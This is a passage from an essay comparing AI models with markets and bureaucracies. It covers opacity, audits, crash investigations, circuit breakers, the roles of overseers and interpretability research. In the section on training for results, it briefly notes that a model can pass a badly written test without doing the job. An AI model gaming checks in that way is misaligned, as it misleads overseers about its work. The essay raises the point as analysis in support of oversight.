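or one in 8,000. If house prices in all three always fall together, the chance is 5 per cent, or one in 20. The agencies' real models allowed for some connection between borrowers, but much too little. They treated local housing markets as if they were Simon's well-insulated rooms.

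According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given that grade that year were later downgraded. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency, so the agencies had a reason to rate them highly. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022), which treats all three as tools for processing information, cites these ratings as a reminder of how much harm mislabelled data can do.

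Investors had some reason to trust the ratings. For decades the agencies had rated the bonds of ordinary companies, and their top grades had been fairly reliable. Many investors assumed that the same grades meant the same thing on a new kind of security.

### Relying on test results

Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Patients accept the drugs because they have worked many millions of times.

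Durán and Formanek defend this attitude towards computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine: if a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a bad machine may have made one good cup by luck. On this account, researchers can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even though no person could follow all its steps.

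Durán and Formanek require people to show that the process is reliable, which Goldman did not. They list four kinds of evidence. The first is *verification*, which tests whether the program solves the intended equations correctly, together with *validation*, which compares its results with the real world. The second is *robustness analysis*, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree, because a result that only one model produces may come from a quirk in that model. The third is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is the knowledge of experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion rather weak evidence by itself.

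Each check may need checking too. Some simulations of how neighbourhoods become segregated start by placing households at random, and nobody should trust their results if the random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends. Durán has since extended the approach to algorithms more broadly, as an alternative to justifying an algorithm's results by revealing how it works.

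Reliabilists claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. Even then, a clean record proves less than people may think. A program with a true error rate of 0.3 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of handling 1,000 cases without an error (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Such a record is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, but equally good evidence for a rate below one in a million would require about three million cases without an error.

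Those cases would also have to resemble future ones. The rating agencies drew on decades in which American house prices had not fallen steeply nationwide, but lenders had since begun to accept borrowers they would once have refused. The Royal Navy made a similar mistake when it replaced lemons with limes.

Humphreys also objects that rare errors can be serious. A face-recognition program might pick out the right suspect almost every time, but a single mistake could put an innocent person in prison. One possible reply is that the required reliability should depend on how much harm an error could do. That seems right, but the arithmetic above shows how hard it would be to meet such a standard by testing alone.

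Employers already deal with people whose behaviour changes. Danzig points out that armies and government offices train and test recruits, then keep reviewing them and expand or withdraw their responsibilities based on experience. He argues that overseers should do the same with machines that change after they enter service, because an initial test is limited evidence of how they will perform later. Continuous review can catch a gradual decline, but it is less useful against an error that does irreparable harm the first time.

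### Records, audits and crash investigations

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no system for warning each other.

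The American government set up a confidential reporting scheme for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of mistakes and near misses to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before it shares what it has learned. NASA runs the scheme because, unlike the aviation regulator, it can't punish pilots, and people have little reason to report their own mistakes honestly if they expect to suffer for it. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can also usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

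Crash investigations follow the same principle. Under international rules, their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the board that investigates crashes does not write the safety rules, so it can criticize them without criticizing its own work. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, estimates that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one per 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Better engines, navigation and training account for part of this decline, and crash investigations helped people learn what to improve.

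Investigators can often find out why an aircraft crashed without understanding everything about flying, because the recorder and the wreckage survive. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so what investigators learn from one crash applies to many others. This prevents another accident only if the problem is fixed in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators recovered the flight data within days. Regulators let other aircraft of this type keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia in much the same way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

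Auditors look for trouble before an accident happens, usually by examining a small part of the records. An auditor might draw 60 invoices at random from 10,000. If 5 per cent of all the invoices were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean sample therefore gives her good reason to think the error rate is lower, even though she hasn't read the other 9,940 invoices or learned how the company works. But the calculation doesn't hold if the company chose the sample or forged the documents.

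False records can do far more damage than missing ones. In Maoist China, provinces systematically exaggerated their harvests. The central authorities took crops based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death, according to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In later decades, local officials also had reason to falsify figures, because their superiors rewarded them for economic growth. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

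Social scientists call this problem *reflexivity*, the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is observing, measuring or predicting it. Li's solution could only work for a while, because once officials know that their superiors look at electricity use, they have a reason to raise it by leaving lights on.

### Slack and the ability to stop

When the other methods fail, *slack* gives people time to notice and respond. A factory with a month's stock of tin can keep working while its managers find out why deliveries have stopped, and a bank with plenty of capital can absorb losses. Neither has to predict what will go wrong. But spare stock and idle capital cost money, and in a good year they look like waste, so managers are often tempted to cut them.

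Exchanges can also give traders time to think by halting trading. After American share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987, regulators and exchanges agreed on *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, and for another 15 if it falls 13 per cent. If it falls 20 per cent, they close for the day. The halt gives traders a chance to find out whether people are selling because of news or only because others are selling.

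Even a very short pause can help. During the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic rule stopped trading in the main share-index futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards. No person could have decided on that pause in time, so the exchange had to write the rule beforehand.

A rule for stopping can also make matters worse. At the start of 2016 China's stock exchanges adopted a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. A market that had reached the first limit was therefore already near the second. As prices neared the limits, investors appear to have rushed to sell while they still could, which pushed prices down further. On 7 January the market was open for less than half an hour in total, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

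Stopping must also leave the system in a safe condition. In Perrow's tightly coupled systems, it does not always give people more time. An exchange can close for an afternoon, but a pilot can't switch off an aircraft in mid-air. At Fukushima in 2011, the working reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. The fuel still gave off heat, though, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling it.

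### Who needs to understand what

Some people need a better understanding of a system than others. Danzig distinguishes four roles people can have in relation to a market, a bureaucracy or a machine, and argues that each calls for a different degree of transparency.

A *user* needs to understand the least. Drivers have to know what "reverse" does, but not how an automatic gearbox does it, and many of them like a car that hides the complexity. Danzig adds that users worry less about opacity as a system becomes familiar. This is probably true, but users who rely on familiarity instead of evidence can be wrong, as holders of AAA securities were.

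A *partner* has to combine the system's output with what the system can't consider. For example, a program may classify an approaching aircraft as hostile, while an officer considers whether the country is at war and whether she has other options. To do this well, she must know what data the program uses, how it can go wrong, and that its answer is a probability. Danzig thinks the two together are likely to do better than either alone, and that an enemy would find it harder to fool both. He doesn't assume that she makes fewer mistakes than the program.

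The people who design or regulate a system are its *overseers*, and they need to understand it better than anyone else. Danzig writes that "distrust is an imperative for oversight", and that other people need only the information their role requires. He doesn't expect even overseers, who have the most time and expertise, to understand a system completely. Software engineers, for example, can read every line of a program and still miss security flaws.

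A *subject* is someone the system assesses or sorts, usually someone who did not choose to deal with it. Danzig thinks subjects care less about understanding the system than about whether it takes account of their circumstances. For example, callers with common problems are fine with a telephone menu and don't care how it works, but a caller whose problem fits none of the options is infuriated.

He may underestimate how much the subject of a decision needs to know. The loan applicant whose bank used last year's salary could say that the system was wrong about her. But to prove it and get the decision changed, she would need to know which salary the program had used, though not how the whole program works.

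The roles also help explain what went wrong before 2008. Many fund managers acted as users of credit ratings, relying on them without understanding how they worked, although they were investing enough money to need a partner's knowledge of how the ratings could fail. Some regulators also acted as users by writing the ratings into their rules about which securities banks and funds could safely hold, which left fewer people to question the agencies' work.

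The methods often depend on each other. Bank customers can trust the accounts because an auditor has checked them, and the auditor relies on the records. The table lists the conditions each method requires. People disagree about whether several of these conditions hold for AI.

| Method | What people can do without | What it presupposes | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular design | Knowledge of how every part works | Separable parts that affect each other weakly or slowly | The AT&T network in 1990 |
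| Coarse-graining | Most of the local detail | That the missing detail doesn't matter for the decision, and that nobody exploits the gap | German spruce forests; Chicago wheat |
| Trust in experts | Checking things personally | Experts who understand the matter, have no strong reason to mislead, and face checks by others | AAA mortgage securities |
| Tested performance | An explanation of why it works | Stable behaviour, and future cases that resemble past ones | Lime juice in the Royal Navy |
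| Records, audits and investigations | Foreseeing every fault, or watching everything | Honest records, and time to apply a lesson before the next accident | Harvest figures in Maoist China; the second 737 MAX crash |
| Slack and stopping | Predicting what will go wrong | Time to react, and a safe condition to stop in | Fukushima; China's circuit breaker in 2016 |

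## The case that AI is a system of the same kind

People developed these methods for older systems, such as ministries, so it matters how closely AI resembles those systems. People disagree about whether AI differs from them only in degree, by doing more calculations in less time, or in kind.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

A system can be "different in kind" from older ones in at least three ways. It may come about by a process that the older ones lack (the *origin test*). People may be able to find out different things about it, either more or less than about older systems (the *inquiry test*). Or the usual ways of coping with such systems may fail (the *coping test*). A system can differ on one test but not on another.

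Suppose a potter in a village of 30 households swaps a jug for two dozen eggs. (Anthropologists doubt that whole villages ever lived by barter, but the example needs only an occasional swap.) That swap and a modern stock exchange both exist because people offer something they have for something they would rather have, and others accept or refuse. The exchange has written rules, millions of participants and automatic trading. Danzig wrote in 2022 that machines initiated about three-quarters of American stock trades. But those machines trade for people who want to make money, so on the origin test the exchange looks like a much larger and faster version of village trade.

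The coping test gives a different result. Thirty households form 435 pairs, few enough for villagers to keep track of through gossip. If the jug leaks, the farmer knows where to find the potter, and the other households soon hear about it. Someone who buys a share usually has no idea who sold it, and gossip about a million strangers would not help her. She relies on laws that make companies publish standardised accounts and on rules that halt trading in a panic. The share market differs from the village only in numbers, distances and speeds, but the village's way of coping does not work there.

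The inquiry test gives a mixed result. The farmer can say why she wanted a jug, while newspapers, as Danzig notes, give inconsistent explanations of the previous day's share prices. But the stock exchange records every trade, timed to a fraction of a second, and the village has no such record.

People who compare AI with earlier systems can reasonably stress either the continuity or the differences. DeLong does both in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*. He lists gift exchange, markets, bureaucracy and algorithmic classification in a single series, but adds that a market is "something much more than reciprocity".

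### The argument

Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, treats markets, bureaucracies and machines as one family of artificial intelligences. He borrows the idea of family resemblance from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games resemble each other in many overlapping ways. Danzig's comparison therefore doesn't require the three to be alike in every respect.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in *Science*, compare large models with writing and print as well as with markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, develop the comparison with markets and bureaucracies. (This is the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that describes how macaques signal submission.)

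None of these writers sets out the case in quite this form, but together their reasoning comes to this:

1. Markets, bureaucracies and AI models do the same job. They handle more information than any one person could, by reducing it to something simpler.
2. Systems that do this job are normally opaque, and people have learned to live with that.
3. AI models have no aims of their own that would make them a different sort of thing.
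4. So AI is a system of the same kind, and experience with markets and bureaucracies is a good guide to it.

AI can be a system of the same kind as earlier ones and still be important. Farrell and colleagues separate what a technology is from how much it changes. They point out that steam power had huge effects on culture without being a cultural technology, while Wikipedia is a cultural technology that may have limited effects. They think grouping large models with print and markets makes the models' potential impact look greater, because print and markets helped to transform whole societies.

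### Doing the same job in different ways

Danzig thinks that markets, junior officials and AI models all work in the same two steps. They first reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, digits or boxes ticked on a form. They then find patterns in those inputs, or check whether a case fits a pattern, without understanding causes. Someone who has noticed that rain follows when the barometer drops can likewise forecast rain without knowing why. Danzig compares all three to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses but could not explain it. Isaac Newton supplied the explanation about two-thirds of a century later.

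This account fits AI models better than it fits markets or bureaucracies. Programs have learned to translate by correlating the French, English and German versions of European Union documents, and their programmers did not need to speak any of those languages. But the price of tin rises because buyers compete for what is left, which doesn't involve searching for a pattern. A clerk who compares 37.5 per cent with a limit of 35 is following a rule that somebody else chose. All three systems do, however, produce useful results from simplified inputs without requiring anyone to know the causes.

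Farrell and colleagues give a more defensible version. They argue that a large model is a *lossy* summary of human writing, meaning nobody could recover the original from it. Prices and official statistics are lossy in the same way.

A language model summarises its training text. Suppose that 1,000 letters in that text contain the words "I am writing to apply for the". The next word is "position" in 600 of them, "post" in 300 and "role" in 100. A model that fitted these letters exactly would give the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These probabilities would not record the writers' names or who got the job.

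A model must also handle requests unlike anything in its training text, such as a letter applying to keep bees at a lighthouse. It can do so only by treating the request as similar to others, which means ignoring some of the differences. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) gives this as one reason the model's summary of its training text loses information.

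On this view, a chatbot that writes a cover letter connects its user with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters it learned from, much as the price of tin connects a cannery with distant users of the metal.

The obvious objection is that two things can do the same job in very different ways. A candle and an electric torch both give light, but only the candle can set a curtain on fire, so a fire inspector needs to know more than that they both give light.

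Shalizi replies that the argument does not depend on what is inside the models. He suggests that neural networks may just be the first technique people tried that worked, and he would like to see how well other techniques could learn the patterns in text with equal resources.

Shalizi also recalls a scene from the beginning of AI in which it is hard to tell a social organisation from a computer. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first ran the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic. Their computer had not yet arrived, so they wrote the parts of the program on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on one card, or supplied the contents of one piece of memory, when another part of the program called for it. The group proved the theorems.

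In principle, people could run a modern model in the same way. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a token. Suppose all eight billion people on Earth took part and each pair of operations took ten seconds. The time for one token would be

405 billion × 10 seconds ÷ 8 billion ≈ 506 seconds

or about eight and a half minutes, not counting the time people would need to pass their results around. This would be an enormous bureaucracy, and its answers would be the same as the computer's.

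So it doesn't matter much whether the parts are people or chips. But Newell and Simon could have explained every card they handed out, because they wrote them. The numbers on the cards for Llama came from gradient descent rather than from a person, and neither offices nor markets produce anything that way. The objection therefore succeeds on the origin test.

It does less to weaken conclusions that depend only on what AI and official forms both do, which is summarize. Any summary leaves something out, so people should expect AI to have blind spots, as official forms do. Farrell and Shalizi add that models trained to perform well on average do worse in rare situations, and may give no sign that a situation is rare. But someone has to study a particular model to learn which cases it handles badly and who suffers as a result, because the history of school inspection forms won't help much with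 that.

### Whether opacity is normal

Danzig argues that people value markets partly because markets are unpredictable. If everyone could work out the right price of tin beforehand, nobody would need a market to find it. He sees something similar in how people talk about intelligence, since they tend to call what a clever machine does "just computation" once they understand how it works.

He also points out that people once found markets and bureaucracies as alien as many now find AI. In the seventeenth century the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man". Weber described officials who had to exclude love and hatred from their work. Standard units such as the metre replaced measures based on the human body, such as the foot. Complaints that these things were artificial gradually faded, and Danzig expects the same to happen with AI. He thinks opacity is a more lasting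 concern.

People may stop complaining about a problem, however, because they have got used to it or because somebody has fixed it. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Danzig quotes, described the rise of the market system as an agony that began in the thirteenth century and continued well into the nineteenth. Late in that period and through the following century, governments wrote laws on factories, banks and fraud. People are calm about markets today partly because of those laws, so their calm doesn't show that a new opaque system would be tolerable without similar laws.

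People also accept opacity more readily in some settings than in others. Danzig notes that commodity prices ought to change with the weather, but that an official whose decisions did so would be guilty of misconduct. A model that helps a trader predict the price of wheat perhaps needs no explanation as long as it makes money. But a model that decides who receives a disability benefit is doing an official's job, and people have long expected officials to give reasons, even if they don't always get them. A benefits agency can therefore conclude very little about how much opacity to accept from the fact that it is normal in markets.

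Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, draws a stronger conclusion from Hayek. He argues that neural networks, like markets, evolution and brains, are *emergent orders*, which are organised patterns that arise without a central organiser. He includes neural networks because training keeps whatever works and nobody designs the result. Ball concludes that rules requiring a perfect explanation of a model are a mistake, and that they rest on an outdated belief that reason can analyse any complex system.

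He supports this with an idea from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. The results of some processes can be calculated without carrying them out. For example, a cyclist who needs five minutes per kilometre can work out the time for 200 kilometres with one multiplication. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its result is to carry out the steps.

A well-known number puzzle illustrates this. You start with any whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and 28 takes 18, but 27 takes 111. The rule fits in a sentence, but nobody has found a general formula that gives the number of steps without doing them. If much of what happens inside a neural network is like this, people could know every rule and every number in it and still have no simpler account of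 why it works.

Ball objects only to a demand for complete explanation, which few regulators make. He welcomes research into the inner workings of models, and expects engineers to make models fairly predictable. American law already requires less than complete explanation in lending, for example, where a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons. A bank can do this without explaining everything that happens in its model, though it may have trouble giving those reasons well.

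The appeal to Hayek has other weaknesses. Traffic jams also arise without a central organiser, so the fact that a pattern is emergent doesn't show that it serves anybody. In Hayek's tin market, a canner who disliked the price could switch to glass, but a person denied a benefit by a model has no such choice. Ball is right that nobody designs the details of a neural network, but one company does choose its training objective, and nobody sets an overall purpose for a market.

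Ball doesn't always treat AI as a system of the same kind, either. Farrell and Shalizi quote him predicting "AI as governments" instead of AI in government.

### Models and the agents built from them

Farrell and Shalizi call it a *category error* to think of large models as agents in the making. A category error puts something in a class it couldn't belong to. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example was a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

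Shalizi thinks people make this mistake because a model produces text that is likely to follow the text it receives. If a user tells it to be an agent, it produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, but this does not make it an agent. He compares the fear that models will become uncontrollable minds to having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. Farrell and colleagues add that people have always used characters to pass on information, and describe chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

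Other writers have supported this view. Underwood argued that AI advanced because models learned to imitate vast collections of text and images, not because researchers had first discovered some core of intelligence. In *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, Slee (2023) pointed out that a chatbot could call itself a squirrel to one person and a frog to another without registering any conflict, because it had no memory of its experiences.

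Some of these points are out of date. Danzig used the deep learning of 2022 as his example and limited himself to "present realities". He wrote that only people had insight into causes, although he added in a note that the line between correlation and causation might prove less meaningful than it seemed. Companies have since built agents out of models. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) describes these agents as systems meant to plan, write code that writes more code, and carry out a series of actions across several applications. Some also keep a memory that changes as they work, so Slee's chatbot is no longer typical.

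Engineers make such an agent by putting a model inside a larger program that passes its output to other software and feeds the results back. A library could similarly connect its catalogue to a program that orders every book readers search for and fail to find. The catalogue would still have no aims, but the combined system could spend the year's budget in a weekend.

Shalizi says language models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and keeps the heating on until they match. A coding agent may run tests on a program and keep rewriting it until the tests pass. The agent therefore has a goal in the same sense as the thermostat, even if the model inside it has none.

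One reply is that agents are puppets, but the comparison only partly holds. Digital Humanities Now's *The marionette theater of AI* (2026) summarises an essay that applies it to agents on social media, since each depends on a person who pays for the computer and connects it to an account. This dependence helps people cope with agents, because the person can stop paying. However, a puppeteer chooses every movement, and people mostly use agents to avoid choosing every action themselves.

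In a different reply, Danzig considers defining a machine as autonomous if it can make decisions and improvise as conditions change, and finds that markets and bureaucracies already seem to meet that definition. An autonomous AI would then still be the same kind of system as they are.

This reply fits badly with the one from Farrell and colleagues. They class AI with markets because neither is really an agent, whereas Danzig could class them together because both act on their own to some degree. Anyone defending the conclusion has to choose between the two replies. If agents do have aims, the third step of the argument fails as it stands, and the defender would have to show the harder claim that these aims are no more troubling than those of a large organisation.

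Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle explore the world, revise its beliefs and form new goals, since human brains do so. But in 2025 they judged existing systems to be very far from this, and denied that adding data and computing power to current designs would close the gap. Five months later, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell granted that the models had improved on various measures but kept to the thesis. The thesis remains plausible for a model on its own, but it is much less secure for the products that companies now build around models.

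### Training for results

The idea that a model summarises human writing also fits poorly with the training that comes after text prediction. A model that has only learned to predict text should reproduce what people usually write, including their mistakes. Suppose people have posted 100 attempts at a type of puzzle, and 90 use a method that fails while 10 use one that works. A model that faithfully summarised these attempts would use the failing method nine times out of ten.

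Suppose engineers then train the model further by rewarding correct answers, and each round doubles the odds that it uses the good method. (Real training is less regular.) The odds start at 10 to 90. After seven rounds they are 1,280 to 90, so the model uses the good method about 93 per cent of the time, and its answers are no longer typical of what people wrote.

Training for results can also produce methods that nobody wrote down. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in one game it played a move that a commentator at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had studied human games but had also played a huge number against versions of itself. It shows that training can take a neural network beyond the human examples it started with, though AlphaGo isn't a language model.

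Shalizi concedes part of this in a note to his commentary. He says that training on human feedback aims, to some extent, at a different pattern from the one in the original text, and he thinks this opens up large possibilities. Farrell and colleagues reply that such feedback is itself human knowledge, since tens of thousands of people rate the models' answers. That is a good answer where people do the rating, but it is weaker where a program checks whether a proof is valid or code runs, because a person may have supplied only the test.

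They could also reply that markets select by results too, so training for results might make AI more like a market. That seems fair, but it changes the argument. AI would resemble a market because both keep what succeeds, and it would matter less whether both summarise what people know. People would also have more reason to ask what counts as success, since firms can make money by cheating customers, and a model can pass a badly written test without doing the job.

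### The differences they concede

Danzig thinks AI will need controls as demanding as those for markets and bureaucracies, though he does not claim that the old methods will work on AI unchanged. People developed those methods over centuries, while the systems were growing. He thinks people will have to build controls for AI much faster, because AI is spreading quickly, works quickly, takes many forms and is powerful.

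This concedes a good deal on the coping test, because differences of degree alone can make old methods inadequate. The methods that worked in a village were not enough for the stock exchange, and the pace of AI could make the methods of today's regulators inadequate too. Danzig does see an advantage in AI entering a world that already has courts, auditors and inspectors, since markets and bureaucracies arose in societies that had nothing comparable to control them.

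Farrell and Shalizi concede that some of the summaries a neural network forms internally may not correspond to any human concept, whereas people can usually say what a price or a census category stands for. They think this difference, which bears on the inquiry test, makes it especially hard to compensate for what the summaries leave out. A minister who knows that the form has no box for electrical danger can have somebody phone the school. If she relied on a model without knowing what it ignored, she could not tell which schools to call.

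## Whether AI is harder to look into than a society

A minister who doesn't know which schools a model overlooks could ask the company that built it, but its engineers may not know either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outsiders are right to be alarmed, because such ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He was comparing AI with ordinary software, such as a delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to.

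A footnote to the essay makes the claim look narrower. In it, Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and human evolution among the things that people understand "at the level of principles but not in detail". The two statements are compatible if an economy doesn't count as a technology. Even then, "unprecedented" seems too strong, since companies have long manufactured anaesthetics without knowing exactly how they work. But anaesthetics are hard to understand mostly because they act on the brain, which nobody built, while a model comes entirely from a process that engineers set up.

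The argument that AI is opaque in a new way goes roughly like this:

1. The parts of a society are people. Other people can question them, and can understand them by analogy with themselves.
2. The parts of a model are numbers that nobody chose. Nobody can question a number or imagine being one.
3. So a model is opaque in a way that no society is.

If this is right, AI differs in kind from markets and bureaucracies on the inquiry test, which concerns what people can find out about a system.

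### Sending someone to ask

D. S. Battistoli argued in a comment on Schliesser's essay about crash investigators that a bureaucracy is easier to investigate than a language model. A ruler who doesn't know why his bureaucracy did something can send an auditor to find out. Officials may lie or forget, but in principle the auditor can still discover the reason, even if nobody could have followed the process at the time. Battistoli argued that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could do the same for a language model, however long the investigation took.

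Asking people for their reasons works well in a ministry, whose staff could explain most of why a school's roof had to wait. It works less well in a market. An auditor who wants to know why tin costs 26 euros a kilo could ask a pewter maker why he stopped buying, and he could truthfully answer that tin had become too expensive. Even with a thousand such answers, the auditor would still have to work out how the individual decisions combined to produce that price. So the auditor example distinguishes AI from a bureaucracy more clearly than from a market.

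Auditors' own work is also hard to inspect. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, takes this point from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who noted in 1755 that the ruler of a nation cannot oversee it as a landowner oversees an estate. The ruler therefore appoints officials, but he can't see everything they do. He then appoints people to watch the officials, and he can't see everything those people do either.

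Battistoli's main example was a program that Amazon built to score job applicants. According to a 2018 Reuters report, the program had learned from old CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers made it ignore the terms they had found but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon gave up the project. This supports Battistoli only in part, because the engineers did find out something important about why the program scored women badly, which is an auditor's job. Schliesser replied that he would not rule out future methods that make the internal steps of language models easier to audit.

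### Experts who cannot explain themselves to everyone

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already commented on the same essay that much of the opacity in relying on a language model is like that in relying on a human expert. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, makes a similar comparison. A doctor can explain a diagnosis to a patient only up to a point, because following all the reasoning would take something like medical training. Yet most people think the patient is right to defer to the doctor, and families leave their homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane. Ross concludes that people want transparency mainly as a sign that something deserves their trust, and that using an opaque model may be ethical if they can establish its trustworthiness in another way.

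The comparison holds for the patient, who can't follow the reasoning in either case, but less well for the medical profession. If the patient doubts a doctor's diagnosis, a second doctor can look at the same scan and follow the first one's reasoning, but there may be nobody who can follow a model's. Another reader of Schliesser's essay added that experts go through training and peer review, and that people have far more experience of how other people go wrong than of how AI does.

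An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to explain it, even to another doctor. One possible difference from AI is that such intuitions often begin as explicit lessons. As a student, the doctor learned which symptoms matter and why, and with practice she stopped having to think about it. Her intuition may therefore rest on reasons that other doctors once checked, though she may also have picked up her teachers' prejudices. An AI model's habits come from patterns in its training data, and no one had to state or defend a reason for them.

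Easwaran also suggested that earlier computer systems made decisions more transparent, and that language models may be reversing this. The designers of Bank of America's system had to turn the informal judgement of clerks into written rules. A bank that replaced those rules with a language model would again be relying on unwritten judgement, and would have no clerk to ask about it. Schliesser agreed about the experts but doubted Easwaran's account of the history. He thought computerisation had usually removed one kind of opacity and created another, for example by leaving databases that hardly anyone now knows how to maintain.

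### Whether people know their own reasons

Questioning officials is useful only if they know why they acted. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

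Some philosophers conclude that human decisions are about as opaque as a model's, and that it is therefore unfair to demand more from AI than the after-the-fact reasons people give each other. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules for AI impose this double standard. Ross notes that others agree there is a double standard but think it is justified.

This argument from equal opacity overlooks that the reasons people state can influence their later choices and opinions. When the Swedish researchers showed people the same faces again, people tended to choose the one they had defended, even though they had not picked it the first time. In a later experiment on political opinions, researchers told some participants that they had agreed with a statement when they had rejected it, or the reverse. Many did not notice and argued for the view they supposedly held. A week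 later, their opinions had shifted towards that view, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Some philosophers call this *mindshaping*. Someone who gives a reason also makes a commitment, and other people will hold her to it. For example, a bank clerk might tell an applicant that he refused her a loan because of a missed payment. If he lends to someone with a worse record next week, his colleagues can accuse him of inconsistency. This gives him a motive to count missed payments from now on, even if he refused her for some other reason. A tool such as LIME has no such effect on the model it describes, so a wrong explanation stays wrong until an engineer notices.

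Mindshaping is a good reason to trust what people say about their future decisions, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what happened last year. Suppose the clerk said he turned the woman down for missed payments, but actually did it because of her accent. He could keep his word by being strict about missed payments for the rest of his career, and nobody would learn about the accent. And he will feel bound by his stated reasons only if somebody compares his decisions.

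A language model falls between the clerk and LIME. Any reason it gives becomes part of the text it uses to produce the rest of that conversation, so its later answers may well be consistent with that reason. A new conversation starts without that text, unless the developers have given the model a memory. Colleagues cannot shame a model into being consistent, but engineers could try to train it to be.

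People also rely on analogy, which may matter more than anything officials say about themselves. A district officer suspects that head teachers exaggerate about their roofs because he can imagine doing it himself. The analogy can fail, especially between people who live very differently, but it gives an investigator a good idea of where to look. Language models write like people, but researchers who look inside them have found cases where it would be a mistake to assume they work as a person would.

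### Taking the numbers apart

People can work out what something does even if nobody designed it, as Harvey did with the heart, so a model isn't beyond understanding just because nobody chose its numbers. *Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

Researchers began with models that recognise images. Some of the *neurons*, the units that make up each layer, responded to recognisable things. Amodei describes one that responded to cars, partly because it received signals from other neurons that detected wheels in the lower part of the car. In language models, he and his colleagues found some neurons like this, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

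The likely reason is *superposition*, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over several of them. A model with two neurons could store three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 |
| Lemons | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test whether a concept is present, you multiply each neuron's value by the matching number in the table and add the results. A text about lemons sets the neurons to −0.5 and 0.87. Lemons score about 1, while bridges and taxes both score about −0.5. If later layers ignore negative scores, only lemons remain. A text about bridges and lemons sets the neurons to 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts score only about 0.5. The method works well as long as few concepts occur together, and most texts mention only a tiny share of all possible concepts. But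 a researcher who looked at neuron 1 alone would see it rise for bridges and fall for lemons and taxes, and could make little sense of it.

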